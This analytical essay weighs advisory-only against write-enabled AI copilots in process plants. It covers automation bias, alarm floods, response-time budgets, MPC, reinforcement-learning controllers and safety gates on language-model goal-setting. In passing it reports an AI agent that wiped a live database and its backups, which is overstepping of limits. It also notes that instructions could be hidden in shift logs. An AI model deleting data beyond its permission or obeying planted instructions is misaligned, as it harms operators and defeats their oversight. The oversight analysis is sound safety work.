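An advisory-only copilot is safer than an autonomous one only if the operator notices its mistakes. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong. An attentive operator who catches 90% of the errors lets through one bad setpoint per 1,000 recommendations. A newcomer covering three units who catches only half lets through one per 200. Human review then reduces errors twofold instead of tenfold because of the staff shortage, and a supporter of write authority can fairly ask whether that is worth the delay.

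Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it in aviation and monitoring tasks, where people overlooked problems that an automated system had not flagged and acted on its bad advice. It also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

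If the same holds in a control room, the design of the approval screen matters. With an advisory-only copilot, the operator has to type in the setpoint, so accepting the advice takes some effort too. With a copilot that writes after approval, accepting takes one click, while rejecting may mean working out another value. The same operator might therefore check an approved write less carefully than a typed one. A company could offset this by requiring the operator to enter a reason or the expected effect before approving, but that would use up much of the time the write saves.

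Evidence from people at their own jobs is less alarming. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. When experts did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. An experienced operator at a familiar heater resembles these experts, but a plant short of such operators relies more on less experienced staff. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites earlier work in which less experienced physicians changed their diagnoses more readily when software disagreed. It also finds the research divided on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

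None of these experiments tested process operators. Their results make it likely that an understaffed, inexperienced crew is a weaker check than a full one, but the catch rates of 90 and 50 percent above are only illustrations.

Operators need a good deal of spare attention to follow vendors' own advice. Bafana Msibi of Schneider Electric, a supplier of automation equipment, says operators should ask why the AI made a recommendation, which variables contributed to it and what context might be missing (Gibson, 2026, *Even in autonomy, human insight remains*). A new operator may not know what context is missing, and one handling three units may not have time to ask.

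#### Loss of skill

People can also lose the ability to check. Researchers have seldom measured this directly in process operators, but they have in airline pilots, who also spend most of their working time supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

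If operators are similar, they would still be able to enter a setpoint but would lose some of their ability to work out what it should be, which is the part of the job an advisory-only copilot takes over. Skill loss is therefore a reason for regular practice without the copilot, and only a modest reason to prefer advice to writes. Operators need practice whether the copilot advises or writes. Water operators, for example, must be able to run the equipment by hand when a power or electrical fault disables the controls.

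Staff shortages weaken the case for keeping copilots advisory-only, but they aren't enough to justify autonomy. An autonomous copilot still needs people to notice when it goes wrong, and the plants with the strongest reason to want one have the fewest people to do this. Honeywell expects Experion Cognition to increase each operator's "scope of responsibilities", which would leave less attention for each unit.

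### The Port Arthur pilot

One argument for allowing writes is that some faults develop faster than a person can respond, so waiting for approval means responding too late. A pilot project at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, provides some of the best public evidence on how much time operators have.

The project took place on a delayed coker, a unit that heats the heaviest part of crude oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. A steam turbine drives one of its compressors. When steam pressure dips, the compressor can trip, which shuts the unit down and sends gas to the flare. Operators can prevent this by cutting steam to less important equipment, but they often had too little time to choose what to cut, according to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025).

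Honeywell (2025) announced preliminary results in which its Operations Assistant forecast five potential events at the coker, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. According to Control Global, the events were dips in steam pressure, and the operators used the warning to cut the steam load themselves. TotalEnergies had wanted 10 to 15 minutes' notice and thought 15 to 25 would be better.

Later figures vary. When Honeywell launched the product in March 2026, it cited an average of 5 to 10 minutes across its pilot customers. Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, told Honeywell's user conference in June that the Port Arthur model predicted dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). Klein works for the customer, so his account is more useful than a press release.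 He said operators had acted on at least two of the alerts. He also said TotalEnergies dropped a model for predicting when the coke drums would fill, because it was right only about 75 percent of the time and the switch between drums depended on conditions the model didn't cover.

None of these accounts gives the number of false alerts or missed dips, and an average of 12 minutes could include a warning of only three. The pilot also didn't test how fast a language model can respond. Honeywell's March announcement mentions language models, which the product's 2025 brochure did not, but the engineers improved the steam forecast through ordinary machine learning, by adding inputs such as how fast the pressure was changing and how far it was from its limit.

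With these reservations, the pilot is evidence for advice over writes. The operators lacked time, and the forecast gave them more of it without having any control over the plant.

### Alarm floods

Twelve minutes to respond is of little use to an operator who has 50 other alarms to deal with. ISA-18.2, the American standard on alarm management, and EEMUA 191, a British guide, give similar benchmarks. About 150 alarms a day per operator, or one every ten minutes, is very likely acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes.

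An operator has ten minutes for each alarm at the acceptable rate, but less than one minute when an alarm flood begins. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can investigate alarms that quickly, so operators silence them to stop the noise and can miss an important one.

The case for autonomous writes is strongest during an alarm flood, because an operator who gets a copilot's proposal along with 30 alarms may approve it unread. But plants can also reduce floods without giving anyone new authority. Emerson reports that its alarm management software cut alarm volumes by more than 95 percent at Romania's largest refinery (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026)). A 95 percent cut would take an operator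 from 3,000 alarms a day to the benchmark of 150, although floods can still occur when the daily average is low.

Advice can also help. At Port Arthur, Honeywell's software now offers guidance on alarms for more than 300 signals on the coker, based on past events and the responses that worked best. TotalEnergies' experts validated the guidance, so an operator facing a flood of alarms can act on it without waiting for someone else to review it. Klein said it was most valuable to new operators.

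An autonomous copilot would not necessarily have done better at Milford Haven. The upset lasted about five hours. Staff kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. A copilot would have read the same false signal. It might have noticed that liquid was going in and none was coming out, but it could have warned the operators hours before the alarm flood began without needing write access.

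### A time budget for the heater

An autonomous write can arrive in time when a person's would be too late, but how often this happens depends on how fast the fault develops. Suppose the fuel gas to the example heater becomes richer, so the same valve opening gives more heat. The temperature loop cuts the fuel too slowly, and a lower setpoint would make it cut harder. The heater trips at 15 °C above the alarm temperature, so if the outlet temperature rises by *r* degrees a minute, the trip comes 15/*r* minutes after the alarm.

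The times below are assumptions for a well-rested operator with few other alarms. The copilot starts work when the alarm sounds and takes half a minute, which is about the average in Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment with real heaters.

| Step | Operator enters the setpoint | Operator approves the write | Autonomous write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator notices the alarm | 1 min | 1 min | – |
| Copilot works out a response | During the step above | During the step above | 0.5 min |
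| Operator checks the response | 3 min | 3 min | – |
| New setpoint reaches the controller | 0.5 min | Almost none | Almost none |
| Outlet temperature stops rising | 3 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| **Total** | **7.5 min** | **7 min** | **3.5 min** |

An autonomous write makes the difference only if the heater would otherwise trip between 3.5 and 7.5 minutes after the alarm, which means the temperature is rising by roughly 2 to 4.3 °C a minute. At 1 °C a minute, a person has 15 minutes to respond, which is enough. The heater trips after two and a half minutes if the rise is 6 °C a minute, too soon for even the copilot to prevent it. Letting the copilot write after approval saves only half a minute, so speed is at most a reason to allow autonomous writes, not writes that need approval.

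The range of faults where an autonomous write might help depends on the equipment. A compressor responds to a command much faster than a heater does, so an autonomous write there might help with faults that develop in 40 seconds. A copilot that needs several seconds to answer can't handle faults that develop in less than a second. Those require interlocks, which are fixed rules that force or block an action when a condition holds, and the safety instrumented system. Faults that develop over hours leave time for approval and usually for a second opinion.

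#### What narrows the band

A forecast gives the operator more time to respond. If the warning comes at least 7.5 minutes before the alarm, the operator has enough time however fast the temperature rises afterwards. The 12-minute average at Port Arthur would meet this threshold, and Honeywell's later range of 5 to 10 minutes would meet it some of the time. If the forecast is late or missing, the operator has only the time shown in the table.

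Longer reasoning narrows the band from the other side. If the copilot thinks for two minutes instead of half a minute, the total time for an autonomous response rises to 5 minutes. A company could lower the reasoning effort to get faster answers, but that may reduce accuracy, as it seems to have done in one of Alhazmi's runs.

Rate limits further restrict what the copilot can do. If it may move the setpoint by only 2 °C every ten minutes and the temperature is rising by 3 °C a minute, it can make only one move before the trip. The company could allow larger steps down than up, since reducing fuel is normally safer for a heater, but an unnecessary cut would send cold liquid to the next unit.

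Conventional logic can also act within those few minutes. If engineers know that a fast rise calls for a lower setpoint, they can program the controller to lower it by 10 °C whenever the outlet is above 375 °C and rising by more than 2 °C a minute. The program acts in under a second, and they can test it beforehand. A fixed sequence could also handle the steam dips at Port Arthur, once the staff have agreed which equipment to cut off first. An autonomous copilot improves on conventional logic only when the fault falls within the band, nobody has prepared a response and the copilot's first diagnosis is right.

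#### Which incidents fall within it

The steam dips at Port Arthur are the clearest candidates if there is no forecast, since operators there lacked the time to choose what to cut. The accidents at Martinez and Milford Haven fall outside the band. At Martinez, staff had about an hour to shut the heater down, long enough to act on a warning if an advisory-only copilot had detected the overheating. Alhazmi's experiment probably falls mostly outside the band too, because it consulted the model at most 12 times in up to 48 simulated hours, which would often have left time for a person to approve each decision.

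Two well-known accidents and one simulation can't show how common such faults are. An operating company can find out for its own plant, because the historian records when each alarm and trip occurred. If 3 of its last 100 trips came between 3.5 and 7.5 minutes after the first useful alarm, autonomous writes could have prevented at most those 3. Engineers could then check whether a better alarm or a fixed rule would also have prevented them.

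## Efficiency claims and the AI that already controls plants

Vendors also promise savings in energy, materials and engineering time. These savings are a reason to give a copilot write authority only if the plant would lose them by having a person check each change. If an operator could apply the same recommendation with the same result, the savings come from better advice.

### Siemens' figures for Eigen

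Siemens reports that Eigen completes tasks two to five times faster than manual work, makes engineering up to 50 percent more efficient and improves the quality of solutions by up to 80 percent. Siemens doesn't say in its announcements what the tasks were, how it measured quality or whether the times include the engineer's review.

The first two figures are compatible if Eigen speeds up only part of the job. When a share *s* of the work goes *k* times faster, the whole job takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of its original time. With *s* = 0.625 and *k* = 5, the job takes half as long. Three quarters of the remaining time would then go to work that Eigen does not speed up, including some review.

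In ABB's drafting test, review took 43 of the 48 minutes that remained per diagram, so dropping it could save a lot of time. But Siemens' figures come from a product that returns its work to an engineer, so they can't show how good the result would be if nobody checked it. They also measure the speed of engineering, and finishing a plant's program sooner doesn't reduce the fuel the plant uses.

Some of Eigen's benefits don't require any authority to act. According to Siemens, one builder of car production lines let new engineers ask Eigen about an existing project, and the time they needed to learn it fell from weeks to days.

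### Model predictive control

Supporters of write authority have a stronger precedent in software that already changes plant settings without anyone approving each change. The most established kind is model predictive control (MPC), which refineries have used for decades. It repeats four steps, typically every minute or so:

1. A mathematical model describes how the plant responds to each setting.
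2. The controller uses the model to forecast the effect of possible sequences of moves.
3. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost that stays within the plant's limits.
4. It makes only the first move, takes new measurements and starts again.

A simple version of the cost is

Σ (*y*ₖ − *r*)² + λ Σ (Δ*u*ₖ)²

where *y*ₖ is the forecast measurement at step *k*, *r* is the target, Δ*u*ₖ is the size of each move and λ sets how strongly the controller avoids large moves. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes this combination of a goal and a penalty for aggressive action as typical.

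Suppose the example heater's outlet is at 365 °C and the target is 372 °C. The model predicts that each extra percent of fuel raises the outlet by 2 °C and the hottest tube by 5 °C. Reaching the target would take 3.5 percent more fuel, but the tube is only 15 °C below its limit, so the controller plans an increase of 3 percent, in moves of 2 percent and then 1 percent. After the first move, the tube has warmed by 12 °C instead of the predicted 10 °C. Only 3 °C of margin remains, so the controller cuts the second move to 0.6 percent.

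These are autonomous writes, though engineers don't usually call MPC artificial intelligence. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, explains that this kind of control works poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and changes to the machinery.

### Yokogawa's controller at a chemical plant

A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Existing controls could not keep its liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat. Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). That is about 96 rounds of adjustment a day, and approving each change individually is most burdensome when changes are this small and frequent.

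Yokogawa's controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. It trained on a simulator of the column, and engineers then checked its choices against past and live plant data. It was advisory-only for six months, during which operators reviewed its proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The companies then connected it directly to the valves.

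The first direct trial ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The controller needed no manual takeover, and all of the product met its specification. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023 after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40 percent less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant as a whole saved a smaller share.

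The published accounts give no separate saving for the six advisory months, so it is unclear how much of the 40 percent came from better choices and how much from applying them promptly. Direct control probably contributed. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff point out that the software can move both valves at once, which a person can't.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, says the controller has been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Sakura was speaking at a Yokogawa conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the article that reports the talk. Four years is at most about 35,000 hours. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in that time, the zero-failure method shows with 95 percent confidence only that they occur less than about once in 16 months. That upper limit is well above the 10⁻⁵ per hour in IEC 61511.

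ENEOS did not wait for that proof because, in Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the controller's actions, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to ordinary control. During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

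### Google's data-centre cooling

Google is the clearest example of a company moving from advice to direct control. In 2016 its AI company DeepMind used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to recommend settings for cooling equipment. One group of networks predicted energy use, and two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could reject unsuitable settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports that turning on the recommendations at a live data centre cut its cooling energy by 40 percent.

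Cooling is only part of a data centre's energy use. In the same test, total overhead, meaning the energy used by everything except the computers, fell by 15 percent. If a site used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, its total energy use would fall from 112 units to 110.2, or by 1.6 percent.

By 2018 the software was applying its choices directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators had asked for this because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose one. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The local control system then checked the choice against its own limits, and it could go back to its conventional rules at any time.

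Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 percent, compared with the sites' historical performance. This figure isn't comparable with the advisory system's earlier 40 percent, which was measured by switching that system on and off at one site. The later figure covers several data centres, and Google had deliberately given the direct controller a narrower range to work in.

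The comparison shows that large savings were possible while people still made the changes. Giving the system write authority mainly removed the labour of making them by hand. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and no operator would want to approve each one.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, better-designed experiment, which tested a similar DeepMind system for three months each at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The AI and the building's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days, and the researchers compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial building. Engineers had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, so the savings might be larger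 compared with a typical building's controller.

These results are a better guide to what a new user might save than Google's 40 percent figure, which still gets the most attention. Data Centre Magazine (2026) attributes that figure to Google's whole fleet, although it came from a test at one site. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are often not comparable and may be of little use for predicting savings at other sites.

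### Neural controllers in refineries and gas plants

Closed-loop neural controllers are now a commercial product in oil refining. Imubit, an American supplier, trains a neural network on a refinery's past data to simulate the plant, then uses the simulator to train a controller by reinforcement learning. Buenemann explains in *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC* that the controller writes to the plant's existing MPC or DCS and that operators can take over at any time.

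Neural networks appeal because they can represent relationships that a simple linear model can't. In a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, raising the temperature produces more petrol up to a point, beyond which the petrol itself starts to break down. A linear model assumes that the effect always has the same sign, so near that point a controller using one can move the temperature the wrong way.

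Imubit had more than 90 closed-loop applications in 2024 and claimed that they raised refining margins by $0.30 to $0.50 a barrel, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024). At a refinery the size of Port Arthur, which typically processes 238,000 barrels a day, that would be worth $26 million to $43 million a year. The vendor's figure doesn't separate the value of direct control from the value of the better model.

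The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes how the Big West refinery in Utah introduced Imubit's system across the site. The refinery began with one fairly simple distillation tower, where operators could follow the controller's moves and see results within a day or two. The article advises building the deepest trust with operators because they can switch the system off.

Yokogawa's method is also used outside Yokkaichi, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Its AI agents there control the unit that removes acidic gases with a chemical called amine. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in electricity use, and says a detailed evaluation is still under way.

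Language models have not clearly reached the stage of controlling plants. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* reports that a Yokogawa speaker told users generative AI could produce recommendations from operating data, "though not yet for closed-loop control". In *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an MIT Technology Review Insights article sponsored by the software company AVEVA, AVEVA's product chief Rob McGreevy expects AI to stay mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks.

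A language model may already be choosing targets for an MPC or neural controller in a commercial plant, possibly in Honeywell's trial at Borouge. The clearest public case of a language model changing settings on real process equipment is still Joo and Kim's experiment at a research institute.

### The argument by analogy

Supporters of write authority can build an argument on these precedents:

1. AI controllers already write to plants safely without approval for each change.
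2. A copilot is also AI.
3. Therefore a copilot may write to plants without approval for each change.

The first premise is reasonable for the cases above, although most of the evidence comes from vendors. The second is true but too weak to support the conclusion. The controllers at Yokkaichi and Google were acceptable because of how engineers built and confined them, and a copilot may not be built or confined the same way.

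| Feature | Existing AI controllers | Copilot with write authority |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A fixed list of measurements, 50 in the cooling experiments | Measurements, questions, manuals, shift logs |
| Actions | Two valves at Yokkaichi, 12 settings in the cooling experiments | Whatever its tools permit |
| Testing | On data from the plant it will control, often with months of supervised use | Mostly on general tasks, unless the operating company does its own tests |
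| Fallback | Conventional control takes over | The same, if conventional control is still there |

A company can restrict a copilot's actions as tightly as a neural controller's by giving it a single tool that moves one setpoint within a range. Such limits can prevent the kind of harm that language-model agents have done elsewhere. *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026), a presentation by Yokogawa, which sells closed-loop AI, lists an agent that wiped a live database and its backups in nine seconds, which it could not have done without permission to delete data.

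Fallback is also easy to copy when a copilot changes setpoints. If the copilot stops responding or someone switches it off, the heater's ordinary loops keep running at the last accepted value or return to a safe one. Fallback is much harder to copy when a copilot changes control logic, because a faulty program it downloads replaces the logic the plant would fall back on. The precedents therefore give little support to autonomous logic downloads.

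The system also needs a way to detect when it should fall back. DeepMind trained several networks for its cooling software and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. An operating company could similarly ask a copilot the same question five times and reject the answer if the setpoints differed by more than 1 °C. This would make some use of nondeterministic output, but it would miss any mistake the model makes every time.

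Testing on the actual plant takes more work. Luo and colleagues found that some of their early networks predicted energy use well while ignoring the controller's actions. The building's old controller had rarely varied its settings, so the historical data contained little information about the effect of changing them. The researchers had to test directly whether the predictions responded sensibly to each setting. A copilot's recommendations could likewise match the operators' choices for months even if it couldn't predict what a different setpoint would do.

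The precedents are less strict than defenders of the advisory-only rule might suppose, though. DeepMind's system in the two buildings retrained itself every day. The researchers relied on 59 fixed limits on its actions and on safety checks in the building's own control system. Frequent model changes therefore don't rule out write authority where the worst permitted action is tolerable. That condition is easier to meet in a building that might get too warm for an hour than in a plant where a furnace tube could overheat.

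The difference in inputs is the hardest to remove. Nobody can hide an instruction in a flow reading, and engineers can simulate the full range of 50 measurements far more easily than everything someone might write in a shift log. A company could give the copilot only measurements, but the result would be a slow, expensive controller that can't read the manuals. The analogy therefore best supports write authority for a copilot without much of its defining functionality.

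### Letting a copilot choose goals for a conventional controller

A combined design is meant to keep the benefits of both. The copilot interprets a request or document and proposes a goal, such as a new outlet temperature, and a conventional controller calculates the moves needed to reach it and keeps them within limits. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) proposes this division because there are few guarantees that physical actions generated directly by a language model will be feasible or reliable.

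The most detailed test is *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026). Rosenthal, an independent researcher, simulated a distillation column in which a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, set two purity targets every five minutes and an MPC carried them out. For comparison, Rosenthal also ran the same kind of MPC without the language model. The table shows the 95th percentile of the error accumulated over a run.

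| Task | MPC alone | Language model and MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the targets from unsuitable starting settings | 162.1 | 58.6 |
| Holding the targets after a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The language model helped when the column was far from its targets, where the MPC's linear model was least accurate, but it made the error about ten times larger when the column was already on target. The improvement is less reliable than it looks, because about 416 of DeepSeek's 800 runs on that task failed. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, completed only 33 of 800 runs.

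Much of the trouble with disturbances came from the language model changing its target. At one operating point, when purity slipped after a disturbance, the model moved its target to match in 6 of 10 runs instead of holding the original. On the heater, this would mean making 361 °C the new setpoint after the outlet dropped there from 365 °C. Rosenthal added one sentence to the instructions, and the mistake disappeared in all 10 runs. But the model then repeated the original target at every decision, so the MPC alone was correcting for the disturbance.

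A conventional controller receives its goal as a number or formula, while a language model has to interpret words such as "minimise the error". This further weakens the analogy with neural controllers. Range limits don't address the problem, because 361 °C is an acceptable setpoint.

#### Checking each goal in a simulation

Rosenthal also tested a safety gate. Before each new target took effect, software copied the simulated column, ran it 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits. If the forecast broke any of them, the gate kept the last accepted target. At the operating point where the model had followed the drift, the gate cut the error in the worst runs from 11.46 to 0.77.

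The gate limited the drift but did not correct it. It accepted the first few steps because they looked safe for the next 30 minutes, and by the time it rejected one, the last accepted target was already wrong. The checks in Alhazmi's simulated plant failed in a similar way.

Of the gate's 590 interventions, 534 occurred because the required purity was exactly at a safety limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. Still, 318 of the 590 replaced a wrong target from the model with the correct one. Another 221 had no effect, because the gate blocked the correct target and then applied it anyway. At one operating point, the gate rejected the correct target at the first step and ended all 50 runs. An operating company that wanted to run its heater at 375 °C would have the same problem if the limit were also 375 °C, and would need to leave a margin between the two.

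Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, use a simpler safeguard. They give each control loop its own language-model agent and use fixed selectors to settle conflicts. If the heater's outlet agent requested 60 percent fuel and its tube-temperature agent requested no more than 50, a minimum selector would always choose 50. This guarantees that the more cautious request is used, but both requests could still be wrong. They demonstrated the method in a four-day simulation of barn ventilation.

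A copilot also needs a good conventional control layer beneath it. When Rosenthal removed the MPC and put the language model above ordinary control loops, the model did worse after every disturbance than the same loops with fixed setpoints. A plant without MPC can't use a copilot as a cheap substitute.

#### Goals, limits and approval

"Choosing goals" can mean changing several kinds of setting. Du and Chan list targets, constraints, controller gains and operating modes among the things a language model might pass to a faster controller. The controller's constraints still provide protection when a target is wrong, but a wrong constraint removes that protection. If the copilot raised the limit on tube temperature by 40 °C, the MPC would let the tubes exceed the old limit whenever that helped it reach the target. A copilot in this role should therefore be able to propose only targets, and engineers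 should set the limits.

This design also means a plant gains less from letting the copilot make writes without approval. Suppose an operator asks for hotter feed to the next unit until the evening, and the copilot proposes 370 °C after reading the production plan and the tube inspection report. The operator takes three minutes to check and approve it. The MPC then adjusts the fuel once a minute for eight hours, making up to 480 writes without approval. Most of the benefit of acting without delay comes from these MPC writes.

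Approval becomes a heavy burden only if the target has to change often. If it changed every five minutes, as in Rosenthal's experiment, three-minute checks would occupy an operator for 36 minutes of every hour.
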